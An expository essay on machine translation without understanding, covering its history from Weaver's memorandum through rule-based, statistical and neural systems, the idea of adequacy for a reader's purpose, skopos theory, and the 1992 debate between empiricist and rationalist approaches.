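# Machine Translation Without Understanding: Whether Adequate Output Is Enough

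## How a machine translates without understanding the text

In machine translation, a computer program translates text or speech from one human language into another. Scientists began to discuss it in the late 1940s, before artificial intelligence existed as a field, and by 1964 Georgetown University had delivered Russian–English programs to the US Atomic Energy Commission and to Euratom, the European atomic energy body. Three kinds of program have since dominated in turn. Rule-based translation uses dictionaries and grammar rules that people have written. Statistical translation picks the most probable output, based on texts that people have already translated. Neural translation uses a neural network trained on examples, and includes the large language models behind today's chatbots.

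Rule-based and statistical translation programs do not understand what a text is about. A program that turns a Russian physics paper into English holds information about Russian and English words but none about physics. In the ordinary picture of translation, by contrast, a person reads a passage, understands it, and then expresses its meaning in the other language. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, the IBM researchers who did most to displace that picture, granted in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) that it has an "overwhelming intuitive appeal" and that many builders of translation programs had followed it.

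Knight's *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* describes what a program on that model would need to translate "John saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". The program would first convert the sentence into a formal statement of its meaning, which requires a dictionary and facts about the world, such as that canyons do not fly. Knight estimates that an AI scientist could easily spend two months on this one sentence, while anybody with a bilingual dictionary can build a word-for-word translator in a day. The word-for-word Spanish is acceptable here because it leaves open who was flying, as the English does, and a Spanish reader can work that out as an English reader would. Knight adds that this takes luck, and that most word-for-word output is terrible.

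### Translation as decoding

Warren Weaver proposed a different starting point in *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he wrote at the Rockefeller Foundation, which sponsored early computer research. He had described the idea two years earlier in a letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He suggested that a Russian article is "really written in English" but coded in strange symbols, so translating it means decoding it. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme. Weaver still sent the memorandum to about 200 acquaintances. According to the historical chapter *The precursors and the pioneers*, it was the first suggestion that probably all of them had seen that computers could translate.

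Weaver's evidence was a wartime story about a mathematician who wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish and enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who did not know Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish, recovered it almost perfectly by the next day. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations.

The story proves less than Weaver wanted. Hutchins (1999), a historian of the field, traces Weaver's mistake to confusing deciphering with translating, which the same codebreaker often does. The colleague deciphered the message into Turkish, which he could not read, and reported that he had apparently failed. Letter frequencies alone would never have given him the message in English.

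Weaver's idea about ambiguous words has lasted better. He imagined reading a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. If the hole shows only "fast", the reader cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole widens to show N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear at some value of N. Weaver treated the size of N as a statistical question. It might be zero in a paper on a known mathematical subject and larger in sociology. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later objected that no number of neighboring words can replace knowledge of the world, but both statistical and neural translation came to use the window of neighboring words.

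Weaver considered "perfect" translation almost surely unattainable and was pessimistic about literature, but he thought an inelegant, intelligible version of a scientific paper was worth having. Around the same time, Richard Richens, who edited a journal of plant-breeding abstracts, and the computer builder Andrew Booth devised a mechanical dictionary that cut words into stems and endings. From a French sentence about growth hormones it produced, in part, "v hormone m of growth act m on certain m species m", where "v" marks a French word left untranslated and "m" marks a plural. It translated the French "pas" as "not/step", since the word can mean either. Richens had noticed that scientists with a hazy grasp of a language's grammar made much better translations than linguists ignorant of the subject. A plant geneticist reading the dictionary's output could supply the biology it lacked.

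### Translation by rules

Rule-based programs grew out of such dictionaries. Hutchins (1984), in *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation*, describes how the early ones went straight from one language to the other and analyzed the source text only as far as the particular pair of languages required. The design that most researchers favored by the 1980s, called transfer, separates the work on the source language from the work on the target language. A made-up sentence, "The green watch works", shows the steps on the way to French:

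1. *Dictionary lookup.* The program strips endings and looks up the stems. "Works" is "work" plus "-s", which may be a plural noun or a verb in the third person singular. "Watch" may be a noun or a verb.
2. *Grammatical analysis.* A rule states that an article and an adjective lead up to a noun. That makes "watch" a noun and leaves "works" as the verb of the sentence.
3. *Transfer.* A bilingual dictionary gives "montre" for "watch", "vert" for "green" and two verbs for "work": "travailler", for people, and "fonctionner", for machines. The entry for "watch" carries a code for devices, and a rule links that code to "fonctionner". Another rule finds the pattern article–adjective–noun and moves the adjective behind the noun. Because "montre" is feminine, the rule marks the article and the adjective as feminine too.
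4. *Generation.* The program inflects each French word according to its marks and prints "La montre verte fonctionne."

The order of the stages is close to that of Apertium, an open-source translation platform. *Inferring Shallow-Transfer Machine Translation Rules from Small Parallel Corpora* (2014) describes Apertium's stages.

The program chooses between "travailler" and "fonctionner" using a code for devices. This is the one point where it might seem to draw on some idea of what a watch is, but the code only selects a French verb here, and no entry in the program connects it with wrists, batteries or the time of day. Real systems also had such codes. The dictionaries of SYSTRAN, one of the most successful rule-based systems, listed some semantic features of words alongside their grammatical properties.

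Transfer also requires a good deal less analysis than the interlingual design, which first converts a text into a representation common to several languages. The English verb "know" becomes "connaître" or "savoir" in French, depending on the sort of knowing, so an interlingual system has to determine which sort is meant before it can produce that representation. Hutchins points out that a transfer system treats English "know" as one unambiguous word and has to choose between the two verbs only when translating it into French.

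In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated Russian–English translation with a program that had only 250 words and six rules. One rule kept the Russian word order, one inverted it, two chose an English form based on the next or previous word, and two dropped or inserted words. The demonstration used carefully selected sentences, and Hutchins gives it little scientific value, though it helped bring in government money. Larger systems had trouble with grammar long before they reached questions of meaning. After ten years of work at Wayne State University, one very complex program still could not parse Russian sentences with more than one finite verb.

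Rule-based translation is an old method, but it can still outperform neural systems. In *Precision over Scale*, Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) built an Apertium system that translates Polish into Silesian, a regional language of Poland, using 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules. They compared it with neural systems on chrF, which gives a score of up to 100 for how closely the character sequences in the output match those in a human translation. On 854 sentences from community translators, the Apertium system scored 61.0, Google Translate 49.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 48.6. The Apertium system also scored highest on a set of literary texts. Google Translate scored slightly higher on a third, older set, which the researchers suspect may have been in its training data. The conditions favored rules, because Polish and Silesian are closely related and there is little clean Silesian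 text to train neural systems on.

The same system mistranslated the Polish for "Your father worries too much". The word "martwi" can mean "worries" or "the dead", and the system used the second meaning. Google Translate translated the sentence correctly.

### Translation by counting

Statistical translation also dropped the hand-written rules. In *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) said their method would not use an intermediate language to encode the "meaning" of the source. They had been working on it at IBM for less than a year and had no translations to show, but they had Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French.

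IBM translated from French into English. The mathematics is the same the other way round. Let *e* be an English sentence and *f* any string of French words at all. Every *f* counts as a possible translation of *e*, with some probability P(f|e), read "the probability of *f* given *e*". The program should output the *f* for which this is highest. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, rewrites the quantity:

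P(f|e) = P(f) × P(e|f) / P(e)

The English sentence is fixed, so P(e) is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. The task is then to find the French sentence that maximizes

P(f) × P(e|f)

The factor P(f), called the language model, is the probability that a French speaker would produce *f*, regardless of the English text. The factor P(e|f), called the translation model, is the probability that a translator given *f* would write *e*.

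Estimating the probability of the English given the French, even though the user wants the French, lets the system divide the work between two models. The translation model only has to measure whether a French candidate contains the right words in roughly the right places. It can largely ignore French grammar, because the language model gives ungrammatical French a very low probability. Brown and colleagues called their translation models "prodigal" because they spread most of their probability over strings that no speaker would utter. A model that estimated P(f|e) directly would need to concentrate its probability on well-formed French.

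Estimating the language model takes only counting. In Knight's collection of English text, "Arabian" occurs 471 times and "oil" follows it 62 times, so the probability of "oil" after "Arabian" is 62/471, or 13 percent. Multiplying these probabilities for each word in a sentence gives a probability for the sentence. The same method would work for French, using the French half of Hansard.

Counts of three-word sequences can often recover the word order of a short sentence. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) scrambled the words of 38 short English sentences and had a program use these counts to put each set into its most probable order. The program restored 24 sentences exactly and produced 8 more that differed from the original but kept its meaning. In one of the six failures, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our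 missions research organization has two."

The translation model is harder to build, because Hansard pairs speeches without marking which word translates which. IBM's program first matched sentences by length. It then treated every French word as an equally probable translation of every English word and refined these probabilities in repeated rounds. In each round, it counted how often two words appeared in matching sentences, weighted the counts by the current probabilities, and used the results to calculate new ones. Knight uses a Spanish example to explain why this works. At first, "la" seems a likely translation of "understand" because it occurs in so many Spanish sentences. Once the counts link "la" strongly to "the", its probability as a translation of "understand" falls and that of "comprendo" rises. In 1993, IBM ran twelve such rounds over 1,778,620 sentence pairs. The average number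 of possible French translations for an English word fell from about 605 to about 39.

IBM's English-to-French tables also recorded how many French words each English word tends to produce and where in the sentence they appear. "Not" usually produced two, "ne" and "pas". In the 1990 tables, "hear" was translated as "bravo" with a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" The program contained nothing about parliaments or applause and derived the pairing from word counts. Outside a debate the entry would be useless, since "entendre", the ordinary French verb for hearing, had a probability of only 0.005.

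To see how the two factors work, suppose the program is translating "on the bank" and has already translated "on the" as "sur la". The next word could be "rive", the side of a river, or "banque", the financial institution. Both are feminine, so "la" fits either. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | P(bank given candidate) | P(candidate after "sur la") | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| rive | 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
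| banque | 0.9 | 0.00002 | 0.000018 |

The translation factor is three times higher for "banque", because translators nearly always turn "banque" into "bank", whereas "rive" often becomes "shore" or "side". But "rive" follows "sur la" ten times as often as "banque" does, so the product of the two factors is more than three times larger for "rive", and the program prints "sur la rive". This is correct in a story about fishing. In "Parliament voted a tax on the bank", the two preceding French words are again "sur la" and the figures are the same, so the program wrongly chooses "rive" again. The computers of the time could handle only about two words of context. Even one more would have required too much computation, according to Wilks (1994) in *Stone Soup and the French Room*.

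A reader can try the method by hand. Knight prints twelve pairs of sentences in two invented languages, "Centauri" and "Arcturan", and shows how to work out a dictionary by comparing the pairs and a word order by counting which words follow which. The reader then uses these to translate a new Arcturan sentence, made of words like "eneat" and "hilat", into Centauri. Centauri is English in disguise and Arcturan is Spanish, so the reader has correctly translated "la empresa tiene enemigos fuertes en Europa" as "the company has strong enemies in Europe" without knowing that it was about a company. Knight concedes that the exercise is easier than real translation. Only two of the 27 Centauri words are ambiguous, and leaving out two of the twelve pairs would make the puzzle insoluble.

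Early results on real text were mixed. In 1990, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, IBM's program translated 73 new French sentences from Hansard, and the researchers judged 48 percent of the results reasonable translations. Wilks, who favored hand-built systems, described the approach as translation "without a glimmering of understanding". He also argued that IBM had not kept to it, because pure statistics stalled at around 40 percent of sentences and the group then added tables of word forms, word senses and other linguistic material. Mitchell partly supports him in *Whether Something Works*, a history of the dispute, noting that by 1992 IBM's program was rearranging French and English sentences by familiar grammatical rules to make them more alike before it counted anything.

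Wilks had a fair point against the claim that statistics could replace linguistics, but it is weaker as an argument about understanding. A table showing that "va" and "vont" are forms of one verb gives a program information about French, but doesn't bring it any closer to knowing what a speech in parliament was about.

### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks have since replaced the statistical method in most uses. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) describes how they work. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. These numbers start out arbitrary and are adjusted as the network is trained to predict words from the words around them. Words that fit the same contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions, and such words tend to have similar meanings.

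The prevailing design, the Transformer, came from a team at Google in 2017. It adjusts each word's vector according to the vectors of all the other words in the passage, an operation called attention, and repeats this through dozens of layers. "Bank" starts with the same vector everywhere, then shifts one way if the passage mentions fishing and another if it mentions a tax. Weaver proposed using nearby words to settle a word's meaning, and the Transformer uses the whole passage. In the original Transformer, a second part of the network then writes the translation word by word, using the processed source text and the words it has already produced. The network contains no dictionary, no rule for moving adjectives, and no separate table of word pairs.

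Developers need not build a large language model specifically for translation. They train a very large network to continue text of all kinds, then train it again on human examples and ratings until it follows instructions, including requests to translate. Its training text will have included a great deal of both Russian and physics.

Someone with enough patience could read every entry, rule and probability in a rule-based or statistical translation program and would find only facts about the forms and order of words and their equivalents in the other language. In that sense, such programs do not understand what they translate. It is harder to tell whether a neural network does, because what it has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers, and Popescu-Belis notes that researchers still know little about what language models represent internally. In his view, whether these models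 understand language depends on the criteria one sets for understanding, and he allows that they may do so in their own way.

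## What makes a translation good enough for its reader

In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel conceded that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". He had earlier introduced the phrase "fully automatic high-quality translation" for machine output equal to a qualified human translator's with no human help, and had doubted that anyone could build a program to produce it. He now wrote that a translation that is good for one person may be poor for another, or for the same person in a different situation. He called this point trivial, but suspected that people in the field had not fully realized what it implied.

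Bar-Hillel thought a program with unsatisfactory output might become satisfactory if readers could ask the computer questions about the text, as users of chatbots now can. He also wanted developers to test every program immediately on the people who would use it. He called the user "the first and final judge", who has to decide how much quality to trade for speed.

Bar-Hillel still believed that high-quality translation requires a program to understand the text. But he thought the attempt to match a good human translator had reached a dead end, and he listed low-quality translation without human help among the alternatives worth investigating.

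Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971), in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, consulted about twenty specialists for the US Air Force and similarly found no absolute standard of quality, only standards for specific users and purposes. They cited the Bible translators Nida and Taber, who held that nobody can answer "Is this a correct translation?" without asking "For whom?" Even a labored, literal version will not mislead a scholar who knows the original well.

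### Adequacy, accuracy, fluency and parity

A translation is adequate if it is good enough for a particular reader's purpose in a particular situation. Nobody can judge whether it is adequate without knowing the reader, the purpose and the situation.

Accuracy is how much of the source text's meaning the translation preserves, and fluency is how naturally it reads in the target language. Researchers who evaluate machine translation often call accuracy "adequacy", which can be confusing because adequacy here means being good enough for the reader's purpose. Parity means that a translation is as good as a qualified human translator's. According to Lehmann and Stachowitz's report, Bar-Hillel had set this standard at the average human translator, who makes mistakes. Accuracy is judged by comparing the translation with the source text, and parity by comparing it with another translator's work.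 Only a judgment of adequacy has to consider what the reader wants to do.

Translations often have some of these qualities without the others. Hutchins (2005), in *Current commercial machine translation systems and computer-based translation tools*, gives "the investment of Argentina in the research of malaria" as typical raw output from Spanish. The phrase is accurate but clumsy, and it is good enough for a health official skimming for facts. Some inaccurate translations are adequate too. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) describes scientists at two nuclear research centers who read raw Russian–English output in the 1960s and early 1970s. The output repeatedly used "waterfalls" where they would have written "cascades", but they knew what it meant and asked the developers not to change it.

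A translated medicine leaflet can read perfectly and still be dangerous if "take one tablet every other day" has become "take one tablet every day". A translated call for bids can be as accurate and fluent as a human translator's version, yet useless to a company that receives it after the deadline.

### Purpose as the standard

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which reviewed translation for three US government agencies, had already applied this standard to public spending. ALPAC (1966) held that quality "must be adequate to the needs of the requester". A flawless, polished translation for a handful of readers wastes time and money, and a poor translation of a document that belongs in an archive wastes even more. The government was paying between $9 and $66 per thousand words, had no reliable way to measure quality, and often did not get adequate translations even from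 human translators. ALPAC concluded that the government should choose between means of translation by comparing what they cost to achieve a particular result.

Machine translation can fail this standard. ALPAC defined machine translation as the production of useful text without human editing, and found that nobody had yet achieved it for general scientific writing. Its report ended most American government funding of the field.

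Theorists of human translation came to a similar idea in a different way. In 1978 the German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed that a translation's purpose, which he called the *skopos* after the Greek word for an aim, should determine how the translator approaches it. According to Schäffner, in *Skopos theory*, earlier theorists had mostly started from the source text and asked whether the translation was equivalent to it. *A tale of two Skopos theories* traces a very similar model in the Soviet Union before the war, so Vermeer was not quite the first to break with that approach.

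Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, the English version of a German book of 1984, write the central rule as a formula:

Trl = f(sk)

Reiß and Vermeer argue that a translation depends on its purpose, or skopos. The purpose depends on the recipient, so a translator who cannot assess the audience cannot set one. Their example is the first chapter of Genesis. Someone translating it as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words as closely as possible, even if the meaning suffers. Someone translating it as literature should follow the aesthetic standards of the target culture, and someone translating it for information should convey the meaning. They conclude that there is no such thing as "the" translation of a text.

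In *Adäquatheit und Äquivalenz*, Katharina Reiss treats adequacy as a relation between means and purpose, and equivalence as a relation between two texts. A word-for-word version may be what a linguist needs to study an unfamiliar language, even though it is not equivalent to its source as a text. It lacks that equivalence because a text is more than a string of separate words. A teacher can likewise use a literal sentence-by-sentence version to check what pupils have understood.

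Several critics thought Reiß and Vermeer had gone too far. Schäffner reports Werner Koller's objection that the source text is the standard for any translation proper, whatever its purpose, and that anything freer is adaptation. Peter Newmark complained that the theory weakens the authority of the original. The theory does require some relation between the translation and its source, but ranks it below the translation's purpose. This dispute matters little to most users of machine translation, who want to know what a foreign text contains. Their purpose already calls for accuracy, and they differ mainly in how much of it they need.

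Reiß and Vermeer count a translation as successful as long as nobody protests, but a reader who cannot read the original has no reason to protest against a mistake that reads naturally. Bar-Hillel's "final judge" can decide whether clumsy prose is worth putting up with, but also cannot detect every error. Readers can be satisfied without getting what they need, so adequacy has to depend on whether they get it.

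Skopos theory also assumes a translator who can adapt a translation to its purpose. Older programs produced the same output for a physicist as for a patient, so users had to find purposes that the output would suit. With a language model, they can state the purpose and the audience in the request.

### Gist, conversation and publication

Hutchins points out that users treat a translation program as a black box. They care about what they can do with the result, while the program's developers care whether it works by rules or statistics. He distinguishes several uses, three of which have clearly different standards.

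People who only want the gist of a text will accept raw output even if its quality is poor. At the European Commission, administrators used it to find out roughly what a document was about and whether it deserved a human translation. The website Translation, Theory and Technology calls this "indicative" translation. It usually serves one person and does not normally compete with translation for publication. Awkward grammar and visible gaps do little harm here. The linguist John Lyons considered a wrong translation more serious than a phrase left untranslated. In *The Feasibility of High Quality Machine Translation*, he thought that a lower but tolerable accuracy might be attainable for scientific texts if the system restricted the style and content it accepted.

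When people converse by letter, email or telephone, the translation has to work in both directions. Hutchins again considers quality not so important, as long as people get the information they want and convey their intentions. Unlike the reader of a journal article, they can also ask what the other person meant. Delay is harder to tolerate, since few people would wait a day for a translator in the middle of a chat.

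Translations meant for publication have the least room for error, because their readers may have no background in the subject and nobody to ask, and the publisher has to answer for the text. Hutchins considered raw output inadequate for this purpose and listed ways people could improve it. A person can correct the output, mark up the source text beforehand, or write it in simplified language that suits the program. Developers can also limit the system to one subject. The European Commission did something like this when it adapted Systran, the rule-based system, to its own documents. In 1987, Systran translated "injury to the Community industry" into French with "blessure", which means a bodily wound. By 1997 it used "préjudice", the correct legal term. A trade official could have guessed the meaning of the earlier translation, but the Commission could not have published it in a regulation.

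Hutchins wrote before neural translation made raw output far more fluent. Raw output is now good enough for publication more often, but the standard for publication hasn't changed.

### Choosing a use to suit the output

Church and Hovy, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and the University of Southern California, first looked for a good way to evaluate the poor translation programs of 1991. They decided that no measure made sense for all uses, and asked instead which uses would make the programs valuable. One review had implied that two systems were about equally good by giving success rates that measured different things. The Canadian system Météo translated only weather forecasts, and its rate of 80 percent was the share it handled without a translator's help. The rate of 45 to 85 percent for the other system, Metal, measured correct translations of unrestricted text, which is much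 harder to translate.

They proposed that a good application should meet as many as possible of six criteria:

1. It sets reasonable expectations.
2. It makes sense economically.
3. It attracts the people who are meant to use it.
4. It exploits the machine's strengths and does not compete with the human's.
5. Its users can tell what the system can and cannot do.
6. It encourages the field to move toward a sensible long-term goal.

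Church and Hovy argued that picking an easy application is realistic if people really want the result, as they do with weather forecasts. They were answering an objection they expected, that such a choice is a way of lying with statistics. The Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954 was misleading because its few carefully chosen sentences raised hopes that later systems had no chance of fulfilling.

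In **extensive post-editing**, a translator corrects the raw output until it is as good as a human translation. Church and Hovy found that this fails most of the criteria. Sellers promised that it would double a translator's output, but in several trials it was slower or more expensive than translating from scratch. Translators also disliked it. In one Canadian trial, the program put a French article in front of every name in a long list of crop varieties, and the post-editor had to delete each article and correct the capital letter after it. Errors like these can madden an editor but would hardly bother a person looking up a crop.

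In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, Kay (1980) explains why a fairly accurate program saves an editor so little work. If the program translates 90 percent of pronouns correctly but doesn't show which ones are wrong, an editor who needs a reliable text must check every pronoun. Finding and checking a pronoun takes much more effort than correcting it, so the work is nearly the same whether the program is right 50 percent of the time or 99. Pronouns are also only one of many difficulties. If a passage requires seven decisions, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

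Kay's argument applies when somebody has to vouch for the text, not when a reader wants only the gist and checks nothing. Even for editors, it proves less than he claimed once a program's output reads well and rarely needs correcting. In 2005, Hutchins reported that many large companies were saving time and money with post-edited machine translation, chiefly on repetitive technical manuals in a single subject.

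**The translator's workstation.** Kay's alternative was to leave the translating to a person and have the computer take over small tasks, starting with those it could do reliably. He described an imaginary device, the "translator's amanuensis", or assistant:

- The screen shows the source text in an upper window and the translation in a lower one. The translator first copies the whole source text into the lower window and replaces it bit by bit, which lets the computer keep track of which passages correspond.
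- Selecting a word opens a short dictionary entry that the translator can expand, correct or annotate. The computer also collects words that are unusually frequent in the document, so that the translator can settle on terms in advance.
- If a term is still uncertain, the translator puts a provisional version in special brackets. Changing it in one place changes it everywhere the translator has linked it.
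- From a fairly early stage, the translator can also have the program translate a selected passage, and can ask it to stop and put a question whenever, for instance, a pronoun is ambiguous.

Church and Hovy thought this met their criteria much better. Because the first version would do so little, nobody would expect too much of it, and its limits would be fairly clear. To justify its cost, it only had to be better than a dictation machine. At the request of a translation organization, Canada's government was already planning a version for its 900 full-time translators, with an ordinary word processor, a terminology database and a program for French verbs. Professional translators were testing the tools. More ambitious tools could follow, such as an archive of earlier translations for annual reports that hardly change from year to year. By 2005, Hutchins ranked such archives, called translation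 memories, as the most important aid for translators.

**Rapid post-editing.** Many of the European Commission's translators had found that it took too long to edit Systran's output into something they would put their names to. The Commission then offered a faster service to people willing to accept lower quality. Translators corrected four to five pages an hour and left the style rough. Thirteen of the 35 translators volunteered, on condition that they could stop if they did not enjoy it. Church and Hovy preferred this to extensive post-editing because everyone involved had a choice. They did not discuss the other criteria, but a reader who has asked for a quick, rough version is unlikely to expect a polished one.

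Church regularly received messages in French, and he and Hovy imagined an email program that would print an English word under many of the French ones. Under "Pour répondre aux questions", the reader would see "answer" and "questions". The reader would then have to work out the meaning from grammar and knowledge of the situation, as plant geneticists were meant to do with Richens and Booth's mechanical dictionary. Such a tool would be inexpensive, and anyone who disliked it could ignore it. Its mistakes would be simple. For example, because the word lists came from Canadian parliamentary debates, it would gloss "le nom de sa société" (the name of his company) with "behalf" and "society". Church and Hovy admitted that it might seem perverse to deliver less than the best available technology, but argued that a modest tool that works is better than an ambitious one that disappoints.

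None of the six criteria covers harm. A hospital that gave patients unedited machine translations of their medicine leaflets might save money and please nearly everyone, but this would still be a bad use of machine translation if one leaflet led a patient to take twice the right dose.

### Weighing benefit, harm and cost

A simple calculation brings harm into the decision:

net value = pV − qL − c

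Here *p* is the probability that the reader gets what they need from the translation, and *V* is what that is worth to them. The reader acts on an unnoticed error with probability *q* and loses *L* if that happens. The term *c* is the time and money spent obtaining and reading the translation. Having no translation counts as zero, so a negative result means the reader would be better off without one.

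The table works through two cases. In the first, a researcher wants to know whether a foreign-language paper is relevant. In the second, a patient needs to know how much of a medicine to take. The numbers are invented, and *V*, *L* and *c* are in the same unit, such as dollars.

| Translation | pV | qL | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, by machine | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 2 | 4 |
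| Paper, by a person | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 40 | −30.4 |
| Leaflet, by machine | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 | 2 | −412 |
| Leaflet, by a person | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 | 40 | 9 |

The human translation of the paper is better than the machine translation but a waste of money, because it costs 38 more and is worth only 3.6 more to the researcher. Even a perfect translation would lose money at that price, since the researcher can gain at most 10. The machine translation fails to give the researcher what is needed three times in ten, but most of these failures are harmless because the researcher sees that the text makes no sense and loses only a little time.

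For the leaflet, the human translator becomes the better choice, even though the machine now succeeds nine times in ten. If the machine succeeded whenever it did not mislead the patient, *p* would rise to 0.95, but its net value would still be −407. Reducing *q* is far more effective. If the machine misled patients as rarely as the human translator does (*q* = 0.005), its net value would be 90 − 50 − 2 = 38, better than the human translator's 9. Fixing only visibly garbled output would hardly make the leaflet safer.

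The number of readers also matters, because readers can share a translator's fee but must each spend their own time reading. ALPAC assumed that raw output took twice as long to read as a good human translation, and calculated that the human translation was cheaper once a document had more than twenty readers (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*). For the paper in the table, suppose that the machine's cost of 2 is all reading time, and that the human translation's cost of 40 is a fee of 39 plus reading time of 1. If eight researchers share the fee, the human translation is worth about 3.7 to each of them, less than the machine's 4. With nine, it is worth about 4.3, so the group should hire the translator.

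*q* is the hardest of the five quantities for a reader to estimate. Readers know roughly what an answer is worth to them and how long they will spend on it, and they notice when a text makes no sense, but they cannot count the errors they miss. To estimate *q*, someone who knows both languages has to compare a sample of the translations with the originals and find out which errors people would have acted on.

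## The argument that useful translation does not require understanding

A reader can work out whether a translation is worth having without asking whether the translator understood the text. The argument for translation without understanding generalizes this point:

1. A translation's worth to its user lies in what the user can do with it.
2. What the user can do with it depends on the output, the user's own knowledge and the stakes, and not on how the system produced the output.
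3. For many purposes, a system without understanding produces adequate output.

It follows that such systems can be useful.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because a system that often produces adequate output is useful almost by definition. The other two premises are meant to meet the objection that even adequate output lacks something if the machine understood nothing. Premise 3 needs evidence from actual use, and its main opponents hold that translation requires knowledge of the world.

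### Three versions of the claim

People who accept the conclusion may still disagree about how much it covers. The weakest version is that translation without understanding is useful for some purposes. A stronger version is that it is good enough for most practical purposes, such as translating letters, manuals and news. The strongest is that it can serve every purpose as well as an expert translator.

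Evidence for one version of the argument may not support another. The weakest version is established if a single physicist uses machine translation to find the right paper. To establish the middle version, somebody would have to find out what people want to translate and how often the output serves them. The strongest version fails if expert translators do better than the machine on even one kind of text.

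Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, defended only the weakest version of this argument. He thought fully automatic translation would be inaccurate for the foreseeable future, because no method let a machine resolve ambiguous meanings. This had discouraged people so much, he wrote, that they overlooked the aims still worth pursuing after a "lowering of the target". Scientists, financiers and diplomats needed accurate translations, but somebody scanning a hostile country's newspapers and leaflets needed speed more than accuracy. The output would be worthless, he said, if even a trained reader could not tell roughly what the passage was about. Only extensive experiments could show whether machines would do better than that.

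In *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) gave their goal as fully automatic, high-quality translation and admitted that they were still far from it. Candide, IBM's statistical French–English system, was then in its fifth year. According to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), when a colleague asked Robert Mercer, one of the IBM group's leaders, how he would deal with the system's errors, Mercer replied that he didn't know whether machine translation would be a success.

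Wilks held that the evaluation of machine translation "must in the end be economic not scientific", because a technology has to add value to something people do. On his reading, ALPAC had found only that the machine translation of its day could not compete with human translation of the same quality. SYSTRAN later overcame that objection by finding a market for the quality it produced at a given cost. In Knoblock's *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*, a printed 1996 debate, Wilks pointed to daily use of machine translation at a US government office in Ohio and at the European Commission, and to more than 6,000 systems sold in Japan.

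Sales are good evidence that some people find the output worth paying for, but weaker evidence for the middle version of the argument, because buyers choose uses that suit the system and may not notice its mistakes. Wilks himself rejected the strongest version, agreeing with Bar-Hillel that good translation must eventually require some representation of knowledge.

### The debate of 1992

Mercer and Wilks were the main speakers at a conference on "empiricist" and "rationalist" methods in Montreal in June 1992. The rationalists wrote rules, usually based on linguistic theory, while the empiricists had programs extract what they needed from large collections of existing translations. Hutchins reported in MT News International (1992) that Mercer called his talk "Rationalist MT: another cargo cult or just plain snake oil?" In Hutchins's summary, Mercer said that empiricists cared about "whether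 something works or not", not about philosophical issues.

Mercer's evidence came from speech recognition, where IBM's results had improved dramatically once statistics replaced rules about sounds. Whitecomb (1992), in *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground*, quotes him as predicting that rationalist methods in translation would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University objected that speech recognition was hardly a success. Mercer answered that it was an incredible success compared with rationalist speech recognition. Kay pointed out that the words that determine a meaning in written language may be far apart, which apparently had not mattered in speech recognition.

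David Farwell's *In Defense of Rationalist Approaches to MT Research* offers what he called a weak defense of those approaches. Farwell asked bilingual people to translate the last sentence of a news story about a takeover, "NCR said it had not decided whether its board would meet before then." A company cannot literally decide anything, so the translators had to infer who "it" was. One Chinese version used the equivalent of "they". Several others avoided the problem with a passive verb or no subject. Most versions in all four languages made clear that the board was a board of directors, which the original does not specify. Farwell argued that researchers could reasonably study such inferences and write them down. But he conceded that he could not rule out the empiricists' approach, since if a rationalist can account for each variant, some empiricist account must exist too.

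The conference ended with a mock medieval disputation, transcribed by Mitchell, in which four researchers defended methods they did not use. Kenneth Church, speaking for the rationalists, said the statisticians were offering a free lunch, "but that doesn't make the lunch any good". Kay, summing up, said that real empiricism would also have to cover how people react to texts and when a text is appropriate. This was a fair criticism of Mercer's standard, since the speakers had hardly discussed what the systems were for.

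Whitecomb described the conference as a victory for the empiricists. Steve Richardson of Microsoft disagreed in Language Industry Monitor's *TMI ’92* (1992). He thought the two labels were misleading because people who wrote rules also studied a great deal of text. He also reported that most participants wanted to combine the methods.

Mercer got the date wrong, since Wilks could still write in 1996 that neither approach could beat SYSTRAN unaided. But Mercer was largely right about the direction of the field, because neural networks that learn from examples now do most machine translation. Rules are still used where examples are scarce, as with Polish and Silesian.

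### Worth beyond use

Premise 1 fits a physics abstract better than a poem. People who read a novel in translation usually just want to read it. A defender can count enjoyment as a use, but then almost anything a reader values is a use, and the premise rules out very little. If "use" means only practical tasks, the premise is false for literature. Neither reading threatens the weakest version of the claim, which requires only that practical use is all that matters for some purposes, such as scanning foreign newspapers.

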